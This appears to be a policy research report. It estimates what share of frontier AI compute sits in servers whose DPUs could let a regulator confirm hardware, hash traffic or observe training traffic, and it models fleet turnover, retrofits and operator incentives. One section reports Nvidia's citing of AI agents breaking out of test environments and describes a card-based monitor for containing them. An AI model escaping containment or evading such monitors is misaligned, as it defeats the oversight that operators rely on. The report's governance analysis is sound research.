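OpenAI rented compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI models OpenAI's fleet as having about 1.48 Hopper GPUs for each Blackwell GPU, and counts each Blackwell as 2.53 H100e. On these figures, most of the GPUs are Hoppers, but they provide only 37% of OpenAI's computing power, or about 640,000 H100e. Blackwells provide the other 1.1 million.

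Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's Abilene site had 250,000 H100e in September 2025 and 510,000 in March 2026, so the year-end figure for Oracle is the midpoint, 380,000. CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e in operation. Counting 20% of that as OpenAI's, in line with OpenAI's share of CoreWeave's revenue, gives about 160,000. The remaining 1.2 million is attributed to Microsoft, as are all the Hopper chips, on the assumption that Oracle and CoreWeave supplied OpenAI with Blackwells.

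Anthropic's total is less direct because it starts from a rival's figure, the 1.4 GW of capacity that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic in a memo to investors. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips drew 52% of that power. Trainium2 delivers less computing power per megawatt than Nvidia's chips and TPUs, so its share of Anthropic's compute is lower, at about 46%, or 550,000 H100e. Nobody has published how the other 640,000 H100e divides between Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, so the estimate splits it evenly between Nvidia GPUs at Amazon and TPUs at Google.

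DeepMind mainly uses TPUs, and the estimate treats all of its compute as TPUs. Meta's owned fleet is about 80% Nvidia and 20% AMD by computing power, but the card models are unknown for both parts of the fleet. SpaceXAI had 200,000 H100e in Colossus 1, which leaves about 420,000 in Colossus 2 and elsewhere.

| Developer and owner | Hardware | Thousand H100e | Front-end card | Back-end card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
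| OpenAI at Microsoft | Hopper | 640 | Microsoft's own; may predate its DPUs | ConnectX, assumed from Nvidia's design |
| OpenAI at Microsoft | Blackwell | 560 | Microsoft's own, probably a DPU | ConnectX |
| OpenAI at Oracle | Blackwell | 380 | Probably BlueField-3 | ConnectX-8 |
| OpenAI at CoreWeave | Blackwell | 160 | BlueField | Probably ConnectX |
| Anthropic at Amazon | Trainium2 | 550 | Nitro | Nitro |
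| Anthropic at Amazon | Nvidia GPUs | 320 | Nitro | Nitro |
| Anthropic at Google | TPU | 320 | Google's own, probably a DPU | The same card, between pods only |
| DeepMind at Google | TPU | 1,580 | Google's own, probably a DPU | The same card, between pods only |
| Meta | Nvidia and AMD GPUs | 1,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 1 | Hopper | 200 | Probably ConnectX-7 | BlueField-3 SuperNIC in NIC mode; assumed for the second phase |
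| SpaceXAI, other | Mostly Blackwell | 420 | Unknown | Unknown |

The table has no row for Vera Rubin because, as Epoch AI notes, Nvidia had not recognised any revenue from Rubin by the quarter that ended in July 2026. BlueField Astra therefore adds nothing to a figure for December 2025.

The generations matter because most of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 was less than a year old. Quarterly figures from Epoch AI add up to about 3.6 million H100 and H200 chips sold by the end of 2024. A year later, Nvidia's cumulative sales had passed the equivalent of 13 million H100s. An analyst who assumed that servers had the network cards of 2023 would therefore misclassify much of that computing power.

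### Turning evidence into numbers

For each segment, the coverage formula uses the fractions of compute for which a DPU is present (*a*), correctly placed (*b*) and able to do the job (*c*). In most segments the evidence is a company's statement or an inference, so the fractions are judgements.

For confirming that a server exists, the central case counts a segment in full if its operator says the servers have DPUs. It counts three quarters of a segment where a DPU is probable and half where nobody has identified the card. The low case counts only the segments whose operators say they have DPUs. The high case includes every card except those known or likely to be plain NICs. Colossus 1 counts only in the high case, which assumes that SpaceXAI switches its SuperNICs to DPU mode. All three cases assume that the cards' attestation works.

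The 50% figure used for unidentified cards is not based on Nvidia's reference design, which would give 100% for Blackwell racks and zero for Hopper servers.

A card also needs enough processing power to commit to front-end traffic, which means hashing everything that enters and leaves. No operator has demonstrated that its cards have enough, so the low case is zero for every card. The central case halves the fractions for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cards because their capacity is unknown. It multiplies BlueField-3's fractions by one quarter because the card's memory is too slow for hashing a full 400 Gb/s, though real traffic may be lighter. Unidentified cards also get one quarter.

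For observing back-end traffic, the central case gives Amazon a weight of one half because its cards are in the right place, but the processor on the back-end version is undocumented. A TPU segment gets three quarters because it probably has a DPU, multiplied by one half for the chance that a job spans several pods. DeepMind's compute would fill more than 70 full pods of Google's Ironwood TPUs, so a large run could span several pods, but it could also fit inside one. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave get zero because their back-end cards are, or probably are, plain NICs.

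Meta and Colossus 2 also get zero in the central case. Which cards they use is unknown, but neither ConnectX cards nor BlueField-3 SuperNICs in the mode they ship in would count. The high case assumes that the cards are BlueField-3 SuperNICs and that the owners switch them to DPU mode.

### What the hardware permits

Each cell below gives the low, central and high contribution in thousands of H100e, before any allowance for who controls the cards.

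| Segment | Confirm existence | Commit to front-end traffic | Observe back-end traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at Microsoft, Hopper | 0 / 320 / 640 | 0 / 160 / 640 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| OpenAI at Microsoft, Blackwell | 0 / 420 / 560 | 0 / 210 / 560 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| OpenAI at Oracle | 0 / 285 / 380 | 0 / 71 / 380 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| OpenAI at CoreWeave | 160 / 160 / 160 | 0 / 40 / 160 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Anthropic at Amazon, Trainium2 | 550 / 550 / 550 | 0 / 275 / 550 | 0 / 275 / 550 |
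| Anthropic at Amazon, Nvidia | 320 / 320 / 320 | 0 / 160 / 320 | 0 / 160 / 320 |
| Anthropic at Google | 0 / 240 / 320 | 0 / 120 / 320 | 0 / 120 / 320 |
| DeepMind | 0 / 1,185 / 1,580 | 0 / 593 / 1,580 | 0 / 593 / 1,580 |
| Meta | 0 / 500 / 1,000 | 0 / 125 / 1,000 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 1 | 0 / 0 / 200 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 200 |
| SpaceXAI, other | 0 / 210 / 420 | 0 / 53 / 420 | 0 / 0 / 420 |
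| Total | 1,030 / 4,190 / 6,130 | 0 / 1,807 / 5,930 | 0 / 1,148 / 4,390 |
| Share of 6,130 (own arithmetic) | 17% / 68% / 100% | 0% / 29% / 97% | 0% / 19% / 72% |

For example, the central figure for confirming existence is:

(320 + 420 + 285 + 160 + 550 + 320 + 240 + 1,185 + 500 + 0 + 210) / 6,130 = 4,190 / 6,130 = 68%

The front-end figure of 29% is an average over uncertain outcomes, because hashing works for a whole cluster or not at all. It does not mean that a regulator could expect to record 29% of the traffic in each cluster.

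More than half of the central back-end figure comes from TPUs, where a limit on traffic between pods would be little use. Excluding TPUs, the figure for limiting back-end traffic is 435,000 H100e, or 7%, with a range from zero to 41%.

### Allowing for who controls the cards

The hardware figures assume that every owner cooperates, but the next two sets of figures do not. In the first set, a regulator can use only Nvidia's BlueField cards, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep their own cards closed. In the second, those three companies also load the regulator's functions onto their cards and apply them to their tenants.

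Both cases keep the rule that *d* is zero for a developer that owns the cluster it trains on, unless a law or agreement compels it. This rule excludes Meta, SpaceXAI and DeepMind, which together use just over half of the compute. Both cases also assume that Oracle and CoreWeave cooperate.

| Function (low / central / high; own arithmetic) | Hardware only | BlueField cards only | Every cloud opens its cards |
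|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm existence | 17% / 68% / 100% | 3% / 7% / 9% | 17% / 37% / 48% |
| Commit to front-end traffic | 0% / 29% / 97% | 0% / 2% / 9% | 0% / 17% / 48% |
| Observe back-end traffic | 0% / 19% / 72% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 9% / 19% |
| Limit back-end traffic | 0% / 7% / 41% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% / 14% |

A regime that relied on BlueField alone would reach very little. It could confirm that OpenAI's servers at Oracle and CoreWeave exist, and perhaps hash their front-end traffic, but it could not observe gradients anywhere.

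The BlueField figure may be somewhat too low if OpenAI uses CoreWeave servers through Microsoft. Microsoft accounts for 45% of CoreWeave's revenue, which corresponds to about 350,000 H100e. If OpenAI used all of that compute, the central estimate of coverage for confirming existence would rise from 7% to 13%.

If every cloud provider gave the regulator access to its network cards, all of the back-end coverage would come from Anthropic's compute. OpenAI used almost 50% more compute than Anthropic, but none of it would be covered on the back end because its cloud providers use plain NICs there. The regulator could therefore monitor Anthropic's training traffic but not OpenAI's, and Anthropic could reasonably object.

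### What the choice of denominator changes

The same scoring rules give the following central figures for each denominator, again before allowing for control.

| Denominator | Million H100e | Confirm existence | Commit to front-end traffic | Observe back-end traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI compute sold by the end of 2025 | 20.0 | 67% | 27% | 13% |
| Five largest sites, latest estimates | 4.85 | 68% | 24% | 8% |
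| Five frontier developers, end of 2025 | 6.13 | 68% | 29% | 19% |

The figures for confirming existence are nearly identical, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Every denominator includes many unidentified cards, which the rules count at half. If those cards turned out to be plain NICs, coverage would fall by about 18 percentage points for all AI compute, 23 for the largest sites and 12 for the five developers, leaving aside Microsoft's Hopper servers.

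The back-end figures differ more. New Carlisle is the only one of the five largest sites with in-house cards on the gradient path, and it holds 17% of their compute. The denominator also affects the regime that can use only BlueField. Abilene holds 21% of the five sites' compute, so the central figure for confirming existence would be 16% instead of 7%.

An estimate therefore needs to state which compute it covers and what conditions it assumes, as well as the percentage. The back-end figures of 8% and 9%, for example, are close, but the first is for the largest sites before any allowance for control, and the second is for the frontier developers if every cloud cooperates.

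### The assumptions that matter most

The next table starts from the central case in which every cloud opens its cards, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change (own arithmetic) | Confirm existence | Commit to front-end traffic | Observe back-end traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 17% | 9% |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep their cards closed | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Google includes DeepMind | 57% | 27% | 19% |
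| Cards prove too weak for hashing, and Amazon's for back-end monitoring | 37% | 0% | 2% |
| Cards prove powerful enough for both | 37% | 37% | 16% |
| A law compels Meta to cooperate | 46% | 19% | 9% |
| All of Microsoft's Hopper servers have DPUs | 43% | 20% | 9% |
| DeepMind uses 2.55 million H100e, the top of its interval | 32% | 15% | 8% |

Access to the cloud providers' own cards makes the largest difference to how much compute the regime could confirm exists. The second-largest factor is whether Google includes DeepMind. If Google agreed to monitoring of Anthropic's TPUs only, the regime would miss DeepMind's 1.58 million H100e. Covering DeepMind as well would double the back-end figure, but only for traffic patterns between pods.

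The third important assumption is the cards' processing power, which barely matters for confirming existence but determines whether the front-end figure is zero or 37%. Engineers could settle it for much less than the cost of deploying a regime by loading a hashing program onto one card of each type, sending it realistic traffic and measuring how much the card can hash without falling behind.

Uncertainty about the weights has a smaller effect. Even a DeepMind estimate at the top of its interval lowers the result for confirming existence by only five percentage points. But the weights can change abruptly when new evidence appears. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the chip-sales data reports that Epoch cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026 because of Amazon's disclosures, a reduction of about 0.7 million H100e. With the old count, the low figure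 for confirming existence across all AI compute would have been 19% instead of 16%.

The largest uncertainty in the hardware-only figures is which network card Google's TPU hosts use. The 68% for confirming existence falls to 45% if none of the hosts have a DPU and rises to 76% if all of them do. Getting the card's part number from Google would narrow the estimate more than a complete inventory of Colossus would.

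### Comparison with published attachment rates

Market researchers call the share of servers sold with a given component its "attachment rate". A rate for DPUs in AI servers would be a useful check, but a rate for BlueField alone should not be compared with the 68%, because most of that figure comes from other companies' cards.

The comparable figure is the share of frontier compute in servers with an active BlueField DPU. That share is 3% counting only CoreWeave's cards, and rises to 32% if Oracle's servers and all the unidentified servers at Meta and SpaceXAI also have BlueField DPUs. A published rate of 60% would suggest that this inventory missed BlueField cards, unless the rate also counted SuperNICs in NIC mode or servers outside the five developers' fleets.

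Patel and colleagues forecast in 2024 that most buyers of GB200 racks would not use BlueField-3, which is the closest published evidence cited so far. A range of 3% to 32% fits that forecast, but this is only weak support because some of the inferences about Google's cards come from the same analysts. Dell'Oro's projection for SmartNICs cannot serve as a check because it covers a broader class of card.

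## How the share changes over time

The 68% figure for confirming existence applies to the chips frontier developers were using in December 2025. Companies are adding compute so quickly that those chips will soon be a minority. Coverage two years later will depend mostly on the network cards in servers bought after the estimate was made.

### A model of fleet turnover

New compute arrives with one coverage rate and old compute retires with another, so:

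later coverage = (*F* × *f* − *R* × *r* + *N* × *n*) / (*F* − *R* + *N*)

Here *F* is today's compute, *R* is the compute that operators retire and *N* is the compute they add. The matching lowercase letters are the share of each that the regime could reach.

Epoch AI's figures give a rough growth rate. The difference between the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and the 16 million running is one quarter's sales, which increased the total by 25%. At that rate, the fleet would be about 2.4 times as large after one year and 6 times as large after two. If manufacturers instead kept selling 4 million H100e per quarter, it would be 2.6 times as large after two years. Both projections extrapolate from a single quarter and assume that frontier developers' fleets grow as fast as everyone else's.

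Suppose the frontier fleet starts with 100 units of compute, 68 of them covered, meaning that the hardware could confirm them. Over two years, operators retire 20 units, mostly Hopper servers, and half of those 20 units were covered. That leaves 80 old units, 58 of them covered.

| Coverage of new compute (own arithmetic) | Fleet grows to 260 units | Fleet grows to 600 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 10% |
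| 50% | 57% | 53% |
| 68%, as today | 69% | 69% |
| 100% | 92% | 96% |

The retirement rate is a guess, but it makes little difference. If operators retired nothing, the 10% in the table would become 11%.

On the fast path, new compute makes up 87% of the later fleet. An error of ten percentage points in the coverage of new compute would therefore change the result by almost nine points, while the same error in the coverage of surviving old compute would change it by just over one. An analyst with limited time should find out which cards operators are ordering before identifying every card in their older clusters. On the same path, chips from December 2025 would make up about 41% of the fleet by December 2026.

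### Vera Rubin with and without BlueField-4

Vera Rubin matters most because it will probably supply much of the new compute. Mitchell reported in July 2026 that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, and that more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries were supplying the platform. These were early systems, since Nvidia had not yet recognised any revenue from Rubin.

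The new racks could also lead operators to retire old ones sooner. CoreWeave said Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as Grace Blackwell when running DeepSeek-R1. This is the company's own inference benchmark, so it doesn't establish the gain for training. But even a much smaller gain might lead an operator short of electricity to replace fairly new racks. The old racks might then go to smaller companies, so they would still count toward the worldwide total, but their new owners may be less willing to cooperate.

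Nvidia has made its DPU harder to leave out. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia says it designs a BlueField into every Vera Rubin system, whereas a DPU used to be an optional card for an existing server. Tom's Hardware describes a similar change in Nvidia's sales, from individual GPUs and servers to systems that span several racks. Nvidia also says that removing the cables, fans and hoses from the compute tray cuts assembly from hours to one minute. An operator that substitutes its own card may lose some of that convenience.

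Cloud companies have accepted such costs before, as Amazon did with its GB200 trays. CoreWeave and Oracle have announced plans for BlueField-4, but nobody has established whether Google and Microsoft keep the DPU in their racks.

How coverage changes depends on what replaces the BlueField. Suppose the fleet grows to 600 units and half of the 520 new units are Vera Rubin. Half is a reasonable round number because Nvidia supplied about 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and some of its later sales will still be Blackwell. Suppose also that the other new compute has the same coverage as today's fleet, which is 68% for confirming existence and 19% for observing back-end traffic.

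| What operators do with Vera Rubin (own arithmetic) | Fleet with BlueField-4 | Confirm existence | Observe back-end traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep BlueField-4 and use Astra | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| Install their own DPUs, with no equivalent of Astra | 0% | 82% | 11% |
| Install plain NICs | 0% | 39% | 11% |

These figures count hardware and don't account for who controls the cards. The 55% also covers only traffic patterns, not contents. If half of the Vera Rubin compute kept BlueField-4 and Astra and the rest used the operators' own DPUs, the back-end figure would be 33%.

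Replacing BlueField-4 with another DPU would therefore preserve the first function but remove most of the gain in the second. A regulator would also need a different company's cooperation, because the card's designer would have to write the monitoring software.

### Retrofitting older servers

Operators could also raise coverage by replacing the network cards in servers they already own. Nvidia says its BlueField platform spans its RTX PRO, HGX, DGX, GB200 and GB300 systems. Front-end retrofits would therefore matter most for Hopper servers with plain NICs, and for any newer servers whose buyers left the DPU out.

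Consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, each with two front-end cards and eight back-end cards.

| Retrofit (own arithmetic) | Front end | Back end |
|---|---|---|
| Cards to replace | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Management ports to connect | Up to 25,000 | Up to 100,000 |
| Cost of cards for every $1,000 of unit price | $25 million | $100 million |

A regime that only had to confirm that the servers exist could use one card per server, or 12,500 in all. Each card would need only a free slot and a management connection, because it would not have to carry any of the server's traffic. For the other functions, the new card has to take over the old card's network cable, or the traffic will bypass it.

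The front-end slots in a DGX H100 can probably hold DPUs, because Nvidia's early datasheet listed two BlueField-3 DPUs where the finished system has ConnectX-7 cards. The DPU models need an extra eight-pin power connection, and the server may not have a spare one. The B3220L SuperNIC would avoid that problem, but it has half as many cores and would have to be switched to DPU mode.

Nvidia's documentation for an earlier RTX PRO server design lists a separate 1 Gb/s management port on both the DPU and the SuperNIC. An operator would need about 2,100 additional 48-port switches to connect this port on every new back-end card. It could instead leave the ports unconnected and reach the cards through the host, but then a hostile host could interfere with a verifier's messages.

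The back end is harder to change, and the difficulty depends on the server. Supermicro offers a B200 server with either ConnectX-7 or BlueField-3 cards at 400 Gb/s, so an owner could plausibly swap them. In a GB300 tray, replacing an 800 Gb/s ConnectX-8 with a BlueField-3 would halve the back-end bandwidth. BlueField-4 matches the ConnectX-8's speed, but its 64-core processor would need power and cooling that Nvidia did not plan for at each back-end position.

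In some newer servers, the network cards have no simple replacement at any speed. In Nvidia's MGX 6U design, a modular server chassis, each ConnectX-8 card has a built-in switch for the server's PCIe connections. Removing the card would also remove that switch, so a retrofit would probably require a new circuit board.

Cankaya's cost limits for a monitoring system (10% of the hardware's cost, ideally 1%) give a rough budget for the cards. If the cluster's hardware cost $40,000 per GPU, a figure invented for easy arithmetic, the total would be $4 billion and the 1% budget would be $40 million. That would allow $1,600 for each front-end card but only $400 for each back-end card. A 10% budget would allow $16,000 and $4,000, before deducting labour and cabling.

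Retrofitting a DPU also costs more than choosing one at the time of purchase, because the operator has already paid for the card it discards. If a DPU costs four times as much as a plain NIC, the extra cost is three times the NIC's price in a new server and four times in an old one.

Downtime would be a smaller expense. If every server were offline for four hours, the cluster would lose 400,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.2 million at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Engineers could work through the servers a few at a time, but a training job that used the whole cluster would need spare servers or have to pause. The engineers would also have to retest the network, and Meta's experience with new firmware suggests this could take longer than the physical work.

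Nvidia argues against putting a processor on every back-end card because, it claimed at Hot Chips, this would take four times the power of Astra. The claim comes from the company that sells Astra, and ServeTheHome's account gives the ratio without any wattages. If the ratio refers to the networking hardware, and that hardware draws 3% of a tray's power under Astra, quadrupling it would increase the tray's electricity use by 9%.

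The first phase of Colossus could keep its back-end cards and would need only to change their mode. Adding Astra to an older cluster requires BlueField-4 DPUs, ConnectX-9 cards, and links between the two.

### Agent security as a reason to buy BlueField

Operators now have a reason of their own to install DPUs. On 28 September, Nvidia (September 2026) introduced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which is meant to contain AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Nvidia cited reports from several frontier developers that agents had broken out of test environments, and argued that controls should be placed where agents can't reach them. Its list of BlueField articles includes one from May on security for agentic AI, so the idea was already part of its marketing.

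The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in an isolated environment and restricts its access to files and networks. Sentry is a separate monitor on BlueField-4. Nvidia (October 2026) describes how they work together:

1. The agent runs on a server with Nvidia's Vera CPU, under OpenShell's restrictions.
2. To reach the AI model that directs it, the agent has to send its requests through the server's BlueField-4, which is on the only path to the model.
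3. A program on the card inspects the requests and applies the operator's access rules.
4. Another monitor examines the memory of the agent's environment for signs of an attack or misbehaviour.
5. The card can block the agent, and it keeps a record that should reveal any tampering.

Much of this resembles what a regulator would want from a DPU, including a monitor that the host cannot switch off and a record that is hard to falsify. But the operator chooses the rules and holds the record, so Sentry does not make an operator under inspection any easier to trust.

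Sentry's servers also may not raise the coverage estimate, because the agents run on CPU servers, which may contain no accelerators. If an operator bought 1,000 servers without accelerators, Nvidia would ship at least 1,000 more BlueField-4s, but *a*, the share of AI compute in servers with a DPU, would not change. The same applies to the BlueField-4 storage racks that Nvidia (March 2026) announced.

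Agent security could still raise coverage indirectly. An operator that already runs monitoring software on BlueField-4 has the staff and tools to run it elsewhere, and may be less likely to remove the card from its GPU trays or leave the card's processor idle. The operator might also agree more readily to a regulator's program if it were already running similar software on the card for its own benefit.

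Nvidia's list of partners is a poor guide to how many operators will buy the hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with the platform, but Sentry is an optional layer. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) adds that organisations can deploy parts of the platform separately, and that OpenShell can be extended to other companies' processors. An organisation could therefore use the platform without owning a BlueField.

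Vellante (2026) argues in *Nvidia's scale-in play* that agents make it more valuable to enforce limits independently of the agents, and that Nvidia is using this need to widen BlueField's role. The argument is plausible, but it draws on an interview with Nvidia's head of networking and includes little evidence of demand. Cloud companies with their own DPUs could also try to build something like Sentry on those cards.

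### The December 2026 storage design

In August, Nvidia presented BlueField-4 as the route between AI servers and external storage, including storage for training. Two months after the launch of Sentry, it published a design that instead sends storage traffic over the back-end network, through ConnectX SuperNICs (Nvidia, December 2026).

The new design is for data processing, such as searching and analysing a company's records for AI agents. It covers two kinds of server, one with up to eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and one with only Vera CPUs. DDN, a storage company helping to validate the design, says the design is for enterprises and Nvidia's cloud partners. Neither kind of server belongs to the GB200, GB300 or Vera Rubin NVL72 lines that frontier developers use for training.

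Nvidia gives bandwidth as the reason. A BlueField-4 shared by eight GPUs provides 12.5 GB per second to each, but some of this work needs at least 35 GB per second from storage. The ConnectX cards provide up to 50 GB per second per GPU. Nvidia says the older arrangement worked well for long training and inference jobs because those jobs use storage only occasionally.

Operators therefore have little reason to copy the change for training. The 18 BlueField-4s in a Vera Rubin rack can together send about 1.8 TB per second, so the rack could write a 2 TB checkpoint in just over a second if the storage system kept up. However, large image and video datasets would need more bandwidth than text, and operators may want one design for both training and data processing. BlueField-4 provides 25 GB per second per GPU in that rack, below the 35 GB per second that Nvidia gives for heavy data processing.

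If frontier operators adopted the design, the effect would vary by function. A BlueField that stayed in the server for management could still confirm its existence, but it could no longer commit to all the data entering and leaving the server, because training data and checkpoints would pass through the ConnectX cards. Coverage for that function would fall to zero even if the number of DPUs stayed the same.

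The change could also remove DPU-class hardware from the back end of RTX PRO servers. Nvidia's earlier design has four BlueField-3 SuperNICs and one BlueField-3 DPU for eight GPUs. The December design uses ConnectX SuperNICs instead. These servers contribute little to frontier training, but their back-end cards are changing in the same direction as those in Nvidia's larger systems.

### How buyers would respond to a rule

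Operators have made all these choices for commercial or technical reasons. A governance rule would give them another factor to consider, and a badly designed rule could reduce the coverage it depends on.

A buyer will pay for a DPU if its benefits exceed its extra price plus the cost of any rule that applies to it. Suppose a DPU costs $1,500 more than a plain NIC, and a rule that applies only to DPUs adds $1,000 in audits and lost performance. A cloud company that gains $3,000 from isolating its tenants will still buy the DPU. A developer that gains only $1,800 would have bought one before the rule but will now choose a plain NIC. The rule therefore deters the buyers who gain least from a DPU, who are likely to include developers that train on their own clusters.

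Buying a plain NIC is one way to avoid the rule. An operator could also leave a BlueField-3 in NIC mode or move traffic onto cards the rule does not mention, as the December design does for performance. Or it could buy cards sold as SuperNICs and argue that they are not DPUs. These choices may have legitimate technical reasons, so a regulator would struggle to prove that an operator made them to avoid oversight.

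A rule that relies on existing cards could start immediately, and it works best if operators expect no extra burden from it. A light requirement, such as answering an occasional location check, might not affect purchases much. The heavier the requirement, the less safe it is to assume that DPUs will keep their current share.

### Counting cards or requiring them

A government could instead require a suitable card as a condition of buying or operating accelerators. Operators could not then avoid the rule by using plain NICs. In the turnover model, a purchase condition that took effect immediately would apply to 87% of the fleet after two years of fast growth, or 69% with slower growth. If it took effect a year later, those shares would fall to about 59% and 31%. Buyers could lower them by placing large orders before the deadline.

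A condition on purchases would not fully cover companies that design their own accelerators, because Google does not have to buy TPUs from another supplier the way OpenAI's cloud providers buy Nvidia GPUs. TPUs and Trainium2 chips provide about 40% of the five frontier developers' compute. A condition on operation would cover these chips and every older server, but it would require retrofits or exemptions. For clusters such as those with switches built into the back-end cards, an exemption might be the only practical choice.

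Nvidia has already attached a monitoring condition to some of its GPUs, though the condition does not involve DPUs. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for monitoring GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the aim is to combat smuggling and diversion. The tool lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of hardware during US government inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will also inspect some equipment in person after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official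 partners.

Nvidia's requirement shows that a supplier can impose a condition without a new law, but its scale is still small. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and even 100,000 Blackwells, at 2.53 H100e each, would provide about 1.3% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The requirement also exempts American clouds, which supply most of the frontier compute in the estimate. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has not disclosed the penalties for noncompliance.

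Fleet Intelligence also competes with DPUs for the easiest governance function, which is confirming a GPU's identity and location. If a regulator can do this through the GPU manufacturer's software, it has less reason to require a special network card. A card requirement would be easier to justify for functions that need an independent processor on the network path.

Such a requirement would have to specify the function as well as the card. If it required only a DPU in every server, an operator could comply by installing the cheapest one and leaving it unconnected. A better rule would specify the traffic the device must handle, require evidence that its processor is active, and accept any hardware that can perform that function. Amazon could then use Nitro and CoreWeave could use BlueField, while an operator with plain NICs would have to add another device.
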